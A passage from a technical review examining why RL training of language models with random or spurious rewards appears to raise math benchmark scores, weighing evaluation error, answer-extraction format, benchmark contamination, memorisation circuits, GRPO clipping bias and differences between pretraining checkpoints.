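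Scores after training can also be inaccurate. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested several published models, averaging 32 attempts per problem. One small model, reported at 46.7% on AIME 2024, scored 30.9%, while another scored 6.4 points higher on AMC 2023 than its developers had reported. They estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone can change an AIME score by three to five points. The gain that Shao and colleagues found from random rewards on AIME 2024 amounts to about three questions.

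### The same answer in a different place

A model can also score higher by putting the same answers where the scoring software looks for them. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain can arise this way.

He took released pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained from it with verifiable rewards, and scored their responses twice. One score came from answer extractors copied from public code, most of which look in the answer box first. The other came from an extractor of his own, which accepts a clearly stated answer either in the box or in the text. The "format share" is the part of the gain that disappears with the second extractor:

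$$\text{format share}=\frac{\sum (g_{\text{public}}-g_{\text{fixed}})}{\sum g_{\text{public}}}$$

Each g is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's, and the sums run over combinations of model pair, benchmark, prompt and public extractor. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one pair gained 30.6 points with extractors that read only the box. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same responses was 9.8 points, so the format share was 68%.

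Lyu pooled 46 such comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with his own, which gives a format share of 82%. The base models had mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences. Other reasonable analyses gave shares between 75% and 87%. When language models replaced his extractor on a sample of the responses, the share was 77%.

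The 82% figure covers gains measured with particular extractors on responses Lyu generated himself, so it doesn't show what share of any published gain came from format. It also doesn't apply to mathematics, where both the base and trained models already boxed nearly all the answers his extractor could read. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the format gain was close to zero with the extractors that read only the box. The trained models had also learned from accurate rewards, so the result doesn't measure the effect of random rewards.

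The format share also depends heavily on the software and the model. Box-only extractors measured a gain of 30.6 points, but on the same responses, an extractor from the Qwen developers that also reads letters in the text measured a gain of 1.0. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, the format share was only 2%, because the base model already used the box when asked and the trained model rarely used it unless asked.

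For random rewards on MATH-500, the better evidence about format comes from Shao and colleagues' own format reward, which directly rewarded the model for boxing its answers. It raised the score less than random rewards did. If random rewards had only taught the model to box its answers, they should not have outperformed the format reward. Format therefore probably accounts for a good part of the gain, but not all of it.

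### Had the model seen the test?

The MATH-500 problems were public long before Qwen2.5 came out, so they may have been in the internet text it was trained on. Wu and colleagues tested for this contamination by cutting each problem off partway and having the model continue it. A model that had not been trained on a problem could not reliably reproduce its ending.

One MATH-500 problem is to count the positive integers n > 1 for which 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power. Given only its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question.

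They ran this test on several benchmarks. With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt, the models reproduced the rest word for word on these shares of the problems:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
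| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The MATH-500 result is very hard to explain without contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's score is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured for it on the complete problems. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is further evidence that the model's starting score was too low.

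Tu and colleagues ran a similar test using the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2025. The newer Qwen3-14B-Base scored 58.2% and 0%, so the problem persists in the next generation of Qwen. As a check, they repeated the test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed fewer questions exactly than a Llama model did. This suggests that Qwen isn't simply better at finishing sentences, although they acknowledge that mathematics problems may be more formulaic and so easier to complete.

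We can't tell from contamination alone what training changed. The model may have memorized final answers or learned methods from worked solutions to the same problems. Shao and colleagues found that it still solved problems with altered numbers, which suggests it learned methods, at least in part, since a memorized answer would then be wrong.

### Fresh arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate problems that no model could have seen. It builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. The Qwen2.5 models, which could not rely on memorized answers, became less accurate as the expressions got longer.

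The answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so an all-or-nothing reward would hardly ever pay out. They used a graded reward instead:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 210 earns about 0.48.

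They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, separately for expressions with five and ten steps. The type of reward made a clear difference:

| Reward | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Correct (graded) | Steady improvement, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model |
| Random | Unstable training with no reliable improvement |
| Match with a wrong majority answer | Unstable training with no reliable improvement |
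| Inverted | Rapid collapse |

Random and incorrect rewards sometimes produced small gains on the five-step problems, but these faded on the ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to learning the format. They conclude that spurious rewards worked on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination, not strong mathematical ability. If ability were the reason, they argue, the same rewards should also work on clean problems.

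This argument is weaker than it looks, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. On the elicitation view, a random reward helps when a model knows a good method but often fails to use it. A MATH-500 problem usually allows several approaches, some much better than others. A long arithmetic expression mostly requires carrying out one obvious procedure without mistakes, so there may be no underused method to elicit. Both explanations therefore predict that random rewards will fail on RandomCalculation.

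New competition problems make a fairer comparison because they resemble the old ones. Shao and colleagues' spurious rewards helped much less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. The newer problems may simply have been harder for this model, but the smaller gain on the later exam also fits the contamination account.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take this as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized solutions. But familiar problem types have standard solutions, so some overlap is likely even in a model that has memorized nothing. A more informative result is that responses on both benchmarks changed more with accurate rewards than with random ones, which suggests that accurate rewards led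 the model further from its original solutions.

### Searching for the memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, first released in January 2026, Yan and colleagues try to explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't give the answers before training if it had memorized them. They propose that spurious rewards switch on a retrieval route that the model had but seldom used. They looked for this route by comparing the original model with a copy trained on spurious rewards.

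Their first clue was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For example, if a model gives every token a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. The model was assigning higher probability to the answers while getting worse at predicting the problems. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

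Yan and colleagues used a technique called patching to find where this happened. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and appears to store much of the model's knowledge. The researchers ran the original model but replaced the output of one part with the trained copy's output, then measured how much of the trained copy's accuracy this recovered. Replacing feed-forward outputs recovered far more than replacing attention outputs. The recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

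Other measurements gave the same location. Problems that the model had newly learned to answer followed a different path through the layers from the rest, and the paths separated most strongly at layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues call these layers the anchor and think they trigger the retrieval. They call the later layers adapters and think they reorganize the model's internal signals so that it can output the retrieved answer.

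They then tested the idea by giving some layers of the trained model their original weights back. They did this on problems that they classed as leaked:

| Model | MATH-500, leaked problems | MinervaMath, leaked problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Same, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Same, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

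When Yan and colleagues restored the feed-forward weights in just three layers, the model lost 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500. On LiveMathBench, the clean benchmark, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored. But the anchor and adapters can't produce the gain by themselves. With the trained weights kept only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, slightly worse than the original.

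A finer intervention acted on individual neurons while the model was answering. Turning down ten selected neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. There was no consistent effect on the clean benchmark. This control matters because the selection favoured neurons linked to the correct answer, and turning those down could also hurt a model that had worked the answer out rather than recalled it. In that case, accuracy on the clean benchmark should have fallen too.

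In their last test, they dampened 50 neurons only when a detector flagged a problem as apparently memorized. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right, and dampening the neurons made the model fail 19 of those 79. The detector flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

### How much of the gain is memory?

These experiments are good evidence that some of the gain is retrieval, but they don't show that most of it is. After the last intervention, the model still solved 109 of the 128 problems. Halving the activity of 50 neurons may leave much of the retrieval route working, so the 19 failures probably underestimate how many problems the model had solved by retrieval, but there is no basis for attributing the other 109 to memory.

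Yan and colleagues also chose the leaked problems in a questionable way. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so a problem the model had actually learned to solve would count too. This is a concern for MinervaMath, one of their two contaminated benchmarks, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems in Wu and colleagues' test. The original model also scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems, even though they were chosen because it had failed them. Its failures must have depended a lot on the prompt or on luck, which again raises the question of the starting score.

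The comparison with Llama and OLMo is less informative than it seems, because spurious rewards produced little or no improvement in those models that could be traced to any set of layers.

Yan and colleagues allow that memory may not explain all of the gains. Training with spurious rewards slightly improved results on LiveMathBench, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better and was making more use of abilities it already had. Shao and colleagues explain a much larger gain in a similar way.

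### Clean problems and other models

Contamination can't explain gains on problems written after the model was trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic in some runs with OLMo models. Chen and colleagues also report gains in models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Shao and colleagues got a version of OLMo2 to improve with format and incorrect-label rewards once they stopped it from writing code.

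Mao and colleagues' result counts against the strongest contamination claim because it shows that random rewards don't always fail on clean problems. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain on their own generated arithmetic, but the two groups used different models and kinds of problem, so both findings can be right.

Chen and colleagues, however, reported that training with random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues stress that surprising results of this kind can depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping settings. They do see agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

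Most of the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 comes from the low starting score. Perhaps two to seven points remain over a well-prompted untrained model, though nobody has measured this with both models under the same good prompts. Given the contamination evidence, even those points can't count as better reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and the circuit experiments show that at least some of them come from recalled answers. Random rewards still have a real effect on some models, including a few cases that can't be explained by leaked problems or by something specific to the Qwen family. The stronger claim, that an uninformative reward is nearly as good as an accurate one, fails on RandomCalculation and AIME 2025, where the accurate reward does clearly better.

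However, even a gain that came entirely from format and memory would need a cause. A reward decided by coin toss doesn't favour boxed or remembered answers over others, so something else in the training must favour them.

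## How can a random reward push a model in a useful direction?

When a capable model is mostly right, most random rewards go to correct answers, but this doesn't explain how they push the model in a useful direction. Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so most of the penalized responses are correct too. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and coin tosses reward eight of the 16. On average, six correct rollouts become more likely and six become less likely, by equal amounts.

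### The average update is zero

The same cancellation happens whatever the rollouts contain:

1. The advantages in a group add up to zero, because each one is a distance from the group's own average.
2. Coin tosses treat every rollout alike, so all the rollouts in a group have the same expected advantage. Equal numbers that add up to zero must each be zero.
3. The advantage is independent of the text, so the expected update splits into two factors, one of which is zero:

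$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't change this. GRPO also divides by the length of the response, but that can't give random rewards a direction either, because a coin toss doesn't depend on length.

Even with an average of zero, a random reward still changes the model. Chen and colleagues calculate that coin tosses in a group of 16 produce advantages with an average size of 0.967, ignoring the sign, which is nearly the same as in a group that splits evenly between right and wrong answers. Each update therefore moves the model about as much as an accurate reward would, but in an arbitrary direction. With no other influence, training would be a random walk. Some runs would end above their starting score and some below,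 and the average over many runs should stay close to where it began. An average gain therefore requires something that favors some directions over others.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping rule keeps the effects of random rewards from cancelling out. They worked out what the rule does when rewards are random, building on an observation that DAPO's developers made while training with accurate rewards. That observation, quoted in Interconnects, is that the rule's upper limit leaves a likely token plenty of room to become more likely but leaves an unlikely token almost none.

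In their runs, each batch of 1,024 rollouts supplies eight updates of 128 rollouts each. The first update shifts the model's probabilities slightly, including those of tokens in rollouts that the software hasn't used yet. By the time the software reaches a later rollout, the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling may already lie outside the limits. With a clip ratio ε of 0.2, those limits are 0.8 and 1.2. What happens next depends on the sign of the advantage:

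| Ratio ρ | Advantage positive | Advantage negative | Average over coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushes the token up | No effect | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushes the token up | Pushes the token down | None |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Pushes the token down | Down |

In symbols, the average push on a token is

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\\[2pt] -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\max(A,0)]$$

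where μ is about 0.48 for coin tosses in groups of 16. Clipping therefore tends to return a token that has strayed too far to the probability it had at sampling.

That alone wouldn't favour common tokens over rare ones. The asymmetry arises because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08 before the clip could push it down, which is impossible, but the clip pushes it back up if it falls below 0.72. No token that starts above 0.83 can be pushed down. A token that starts at 0.02 can be pushed both ways, down if it rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016. It also reaches the upper limit a little sooner, because it has to grow only 1.2-fold to get there but shrink 1.25-fold to reach the lower one. Shao and colleagues infer that, over many steps, probability collects on whatever the model already tends to write.

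If that is right, random rewards should help only models whose usual habits are good. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fit this prediction. Both usually write code, but doing so helps only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and random rewards didn't clearly help the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues offered this mechanism as a conjecture and left the details to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation.

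### The two halves of the clip

The upper and lower limits turn out to work against each other. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how each one changes policy entropy. For random rewards, one version of their result says that the entropy H at a given position in the text changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx\kappa\big[\,p_{\text{low}}(S_{\text{low}}-\mathcal H)-p_{\text{high}}(S_{\text{high}}-\mathcal H)\big]$$

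Here p<sub>low</sub> and p<sub>high</sub> are the model's chances of writing a token that has fallen below the lower limit or risen above the upper one. S<sub>low</sub> and S<sub>high</sub> are the averages of −log π for those tokens, which are large when the tokens are rare. The constant κ is positive and grows with the learning rate and the size of the advantages.

Suppose the entropy H is 0.5 and the tokens outside both limits have a probability of about 0.02, so that −log π is 3.9 and exceeds H by 3.4 in both cases. The lower limit stops rare tokens from becoming even less likely, which raises entropy, while the upper limit stops them from becoming more likely, which lowers it. If the two limits act equally often, their effects cancel, so Shao and colleagues' explanation holds only if the upper limit acts more often.

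Park and colleagues stress that the signs hold because trained language models put most of their probability on a few tokens, and that the same limits could affect another kind of policy differently. They prove the result for a simplified model in which every token in every context has its own parameter. A real network shares parameters across tokens and contexts, so raising one token's probability also changes many others.

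### Training without the clip

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping out of action. They did this in three ways:

- They deleted the clip from the objective and kept the eight updates per batch.
- They used all 1,024 rollouts in a single update, when every ratio is still 1 and the clip never acts.
- They sampled only eight problems at a time, which gives 128 rollouts, again enough for just one update.

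With clipping, the average probability of the tokens the model sampled rose along with its score and its use of code. In the main comparison, none of the three runs without clipping reproduced the gain within 650 steps, and their average token probability stayed roughly constant.

Repeating the runs with different random seeds gave less clear results. The single-update runs stayed within a narrow range, but the runs with the clip deleted varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. On average, none of the three versions improved meaningfully, while the clipped runs improved consistently.

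The single-update versions are weaker evidence than they look because they also make one-eighth as many updates per step, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. The 200 steps of the repeated runs contain only as many updates as 25 ordinary steps, so these models' performance may have held steady simply because training hadn't changed them much. The 650 steps of the main comparison contain as many updates as about 81 ordinary steps. That should have been enough to show some improvement, since random rewards with clipping raised this model's score significantly within the first 50 ordinary steps. The fairest comparison removes clipping but keeps the number of updates the same, and its runs gave conflicting results.

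In their experiments, the model also eventually gained about as much when only one rollout in a thousand earned a reward, which fits poorly with the clipping explanation. Clipping has no effect on a rollout whose advantage is zero, so in those runs it could act on only roughly one-sixtieth as much text. Common optimizers enlarge small, infrequent updates, which may partly compensate, but the result is at least as easy to explain by random wandering as by a steady push from clipping.

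### Is the clip big enough to matter?

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping is far too small an effect to explain the gains. They compare the objective for one rollout without clipping, which is the sum of ρ<sub>t</sub>A over its tokens, with the correction that the upper limit makes to it:

$$C^+=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big((1+\varepsilon)-\rho_t\big)\,A\;\mathbf 1[\rho_t>1+\varepsilon]$$

L is the number of tokens. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens and usually affected about 0.1%. They put that rate into a general bound, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, groups of 16 and responses of 4,096 tokens, and found that the unclipped objective was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that the correction can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

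This doesn't follow, because the bound compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the large term points a different way each time and averages out, while a small bias can add up. Suppose each update moves the model one unit left or right at random, plus 1/17 of a unit to the right. After n updates, the random part is typically √n units and the steady part is n/17, so the two are equal after 289 updates. Shao and colleagues' 300 steps contain 2,400 updates, after which the steady part is about 141 units and the random part about 49.

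The bound also applies to the value of the objective, but the model's updates depend on the gradient. For a token with a ratio of 1.25, the upper limit removes only 4% of the value but all of the gradient. However, the true correction may be much smaller than the bound allows, and corrections to different tokens may cancel. The calculation therefore doesn't establish whether the clipping bias matters.

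Their experiments are harder to dismiss because they used the same model, DeepScaleR problems and settings as Shao and colleagues, including a clip ratio of 0.2 and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They did several independent runs with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it, which is nearly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found.

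### Lower entropy without higher accuracy

Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model more confident. In their random-reward runs, policy entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Rewarding confidence directly can raise scores, at least for a while, so falling entropy could plausibly explain the gains. Park and colleagues give this explanation, describing falling entropy as the consistent driver of what happens under random rewards across many model families.

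To see why entropy moves at all without clipping, take a model that chooses between two answers and gives one of them probability β. Chen and colleagues show that a small unclipped update with random rewards changes the expected entropy by a negative multiple of

$$\Phi(\beta)=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Φ is positive when β lies between about 0.18 and 0.82, so entropy tends to fall in that range and rise outside it. At β = 0.5, entropy is at its maximum of 0.693, so any move lowers it. At β = 0.9, a random move might take β to 0.937 or 0.845 with equal chance. Entropy would then go from 0.325 to either 0.236 or 0.431, which average 0.333, slightly higher than where it started. A model that is sure of most of its tokens can therefore become less sure under purely random rewards, which fits the rise in entropy observed without clipping.

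But lower entropy didn't reliably bring higher accuracy. In the unclipped runs, accuracy and entropy rose together. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with clipping, on past AIME problems, which are harder for it than DeepScaleR. Over 20 passes through the data, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningfully improving. In one example they give of such difficult training, the model became very confident and settled on a poor policy.

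Becoming more confident makes a model more accurate if most of its probability is already on correct answers, and less accurate otherwise. The results therefore show that lower entropy doesn't always mean higher accuracy. They are consistent with a weaker version of Park and colleagues' view, in which falling entropy drives the gains of models that were mostly right to begin with. But this version can't explain the unclipped runs that improved as entropy rose.

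### Strong and weak models

Two stronger models did better on the AIME problems, improving steadily in the early passes. They were QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The distilled Llama also gained on MATH-500 when Chen and colleagues trained it with random rewards and clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 its updates became enormous and its accuracy collapsed, which may be the clearest demonstration of why clipping is used.

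These gains show that the effect extends beyond Qwen2.5-Math. They are consistent with Shao and colleagues' finding that ordinary Llama models don't benefit, because imitating R1 had already changed this model a great deal. It writes long solutions, and Chen and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so part of its improvement could come from finishing more solutions within the limit. They also say that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their argument that contamination doesn't explain the gains relies partly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have seen the test but didn't gain as much. This suggests that having seen the test isn't enough for a gain, though it may still contribute.

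To explain why strong models benefit, Chen and colleagues propose a model of reward misalignment. Take a group of G rollouts, of which n are correct. With an accurate reward, the correct rollouts together receive a reward above the group average of

$$n\Big(1-\frac nG\Big)$$

The "damage" Δ is how much of this a random reward takes away. Its average and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

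Here are the numbers for groups of 16 and three models of different strength:

| Correct of 16 | Correct rollouts rewarded, on average | Wrong rollouts rewarded, on average | Average damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (strong) | 7 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 (middling) | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 (weak) | 1 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that damage falls as a model gets stronger, which is true from eight correct rollouts upwards. This fits their observation that training runs fluctuate more when a model starts near 50% accuracy than near 70%. But the formula is symmetric, so the weak model suffers no more damage than the strong one. They distinguish the two by which mistake is more common. With the strong model, correct rollouts that go unrewarded nearly always outnumber wrong rollouts that get rewarded, while with the weak model the reverse is nearly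 always true. They argue that rewarding wrong answers does more harm, so strong models are more likely to improve.

This explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but not why they should improve it. The average damage equals the whole advantage that an accurate reward would have given the correct rollouts, so a random reward gives correct answers no net support in either model. The strong model's seven rewarded correct answers are offset by seven penalized ones, which is the objection Shao and colleagues raised to the simplest explanation. Something else has to turn low damage into a gain. Rollout quality can't fully explain the gain either, since Mao and colleagues found that two checkpoints of one model gained different amounts from identical rollouts and random rewards.

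### Other algorithms on the same coin tosses

If clipping or some other shortcut in GRPO creates the effect, an algorithm without such shortcuts should show none. Oertell and colleagues used random rewards to test this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with four algorithms. PPO and GRPO both clip. The other two are designed to follow the true policy gradient, which is zero on average when rewards are random. RLoo compares each reward with the average of the *other* rollouts in the group:

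$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

REBEL takes two responses to the same prompt and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference between their rewards. If that difference is noise, the best fit on average leaves the relative probability unchanged.

Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain from random rewards. RLoo and REBEL improved the model with accurate rewards and left its performance flat with random ones. With random rewards, PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably in both directions. GRPO, for example, raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to heuristics in the two algorithms. Chen and colleagues say that Oertell's group also blames evaluation artifacts, but the group mentions only the heuristics in its own summary.

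They then ran a test without language, using a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options gave the same average reward. The plain policy-gradient method did not favour either option, but GRPO drifted towards whichever one was more likely at the start. This is good evidence that GRPO has a built-in bias towards the prior, as Shao and colleagues' derivation implies. Clipping is the most likely cause, because dividing by the standard deviation leaves the average advantage at zero when the rewards are random.

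A bias that appears in a two-option problem could still be too weak to notice in a model with 7 billion parameters, where the noise is much larger. If the bias were strong in that model, GRPO should have moved accuracy in the same direction with both seeds.

### Where the studies conflict

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, so the results are easier to compare than most in this field:

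| Study | Training problems | Alternative to clipped GRPO | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | DeepScaleR | Clip deleted, or one update per batch | Gains in all seeds tried, on their account | No gain on average, though some runs rise a lot |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepScaleR | Clip deleted | Some runs decline | Runs often improve |
| Oertell and colleagues | MATH | RLoo and REBEL | One seed rises, another falls | Flat |

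Chen and colleagues deleted the same rule from the same algorithm as Shao and colleagues but got opposite results. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt, while Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of verl, a different software package for this kind of training. Both prompts ask for a boxed answer, but wording alone can move this model's starting score between about 49% and 69%. Chen and colleagues saw training change from unstable to smooth over roughly the same range of starting scores, so a prompt could affect the stability of a run as well as the size of the gain.

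The amount of clipping also depends on the number of updates per batch. If the software makes only one, clipping can be enabled but have no effect. Two experiments with the same clip ratio can therefore have different amounts of clipping, so the share of tokens outside the limits is a better measure of clipping than the ratio itself.

Oertell and colleagues' flat results without clipping don't really contradict Chen and colleagues' improvements, because RLoo and REBEL differ from GRPO in more than clipping. The GRPO seed that declined is hard to reconcile with the consistent gains Shao and colleagues report, but it agrees with Chen and colleagues' clipped runs.

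Chen and colleagues' comparison of strong and weak models doesn't isolate the effect of model strength. They average six runs for each of three models, but the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs used no clipping, while the runs of the other two models did. They report that clipping changes how this kind of training behaves.

Shao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all find that clipping, or at least its upper limit, concentrates a model's probability. Oertell and colleagues see the same tendency in the bandit. The groups still disagree about whether this concentration raises accuracy, and whether accuracy can rise consistently without it.

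### Drift or luck?

Averaging over many runs reveals a drift despite the variation that luck causes between them. With only a few runs, drift and luck are hard to tell apart, and this model's tendencies make it harder.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes code in 65% of its answers, and those answers are correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Suppose random rewards have no systematic effect, so the average share of answers with code stays at 65% over many runs, but each run drifts until it always writes code or never does. Then 65% of the runs must end with code and 35% without. Most runs would rise from 49% accuracy to about 61%, and the others would fall to 28%. Average accuracy would stay at 49%, but in a set of three runs, all three would improve 27% of the time, and in a set of six, at least five would improve about 32% of the time.

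Such a run would also tend to stay where it ended up, because once every rollout in a group contains code, a random reward can't favour code over anything else. Shao and colleagues describe this pattern in their runs, with an initial random walk followed by stable high accuracy.

This can't be the full explanation, because their random-reward model reached 70.8%, well above 61%. It must have picked up other good habits or become more accurate with the ones it had. But the example shows that most runs improving isn't evidence of a drift when the model starts out favouring the better method.

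A simple experiment would separate drift from luck. Experimenters would start dozens of runs from the same model, half with clipping and half without. Both halves would use the same prompt and the same number of updates per batch, and the stopping point would be chosen in advance. The experimenters would compare average scores, not the best runs. If final scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 runs per side. Detecting a 5-point difference requires about 63 per side.

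Pairing the runs could reduce the compute this takes. In each pair, the second run would reverse the coin tosses of the first, so that heads earns 0 and tails earns 1. At the start, each rollout would have opposite advantages in the two runs, so the effects of luck would largely cancel. Any change the two runs share is then more likely to be drift. The cancellation weakens as the two models diverge and produce different rollouts, so the method would work best over short stretches of training or on a fixed set of responses.

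The test problems would have to be newer than the model. Otherwise, a model that recalled more answers from memory would appear to have improved. The problems should also let a model improve by using better methods, which the generated arithmetic in *Reasoning or Memorization?* hardly did.

If only the clipped runs improve on average, Shao and colleagues are right about the cause. If neither half improves on average but results vary widely within both, the reported gains were mostly luck, helped by a good prior. Chen and colleagues' runs hint that the unclipped runs may also improve on average. In that case, something other than clipping would be producing gains from random rewards, and neither the zero-mean argument nor the reward-misalignment model accounts for it.

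## Which base models improve without correct feedback?

When trained with the same algorithm and the same kind of coin-toss rewards, some models improve and others get worse, so the result must depend at least partly on the model. Comparing Qwen with Llama can't isolate the cause, because the two families differ in architecture, training text and later fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing checkpoints from a single model's pretraining.

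### Three stages in one model

Mao and colleagues mainly studied OLMo2-7B, which first learned from 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text (pre-training). Mid-training then added up to 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including material in the style of grade-school math problems. They took 25 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from pre-training and 12 from mid-training. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on program-generated arithmetic word problems, with four runs using correct rewards and eight using rewards decided by coin toss. They then tested the trained models on 200 other problems of the same kind.

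They describe three stages, which these checkpoints illustrate:

| Checkpoint | Stage | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | Dormant | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pre-training | Receptive | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Autodidactic | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |

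A dormant model learns from neither correct nor random rewards. A receptive model learns a lot from correct rewards but little from random ones, and an autodidactic (self-taught) model can improve with both.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker than the table suggests, because the last row shows the mid-training checkpoint with the largest average gain of the twelve. The average effect of random rewards on these checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and four of the twelve got worse on average. The mean over all twelve is a gain of only 3.7 points, slightly less than the gain at the end of pre-training. Mid-training had a clearer effect on the spread of scores. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pre-training checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, compared with 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% at some point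 but ended below it.

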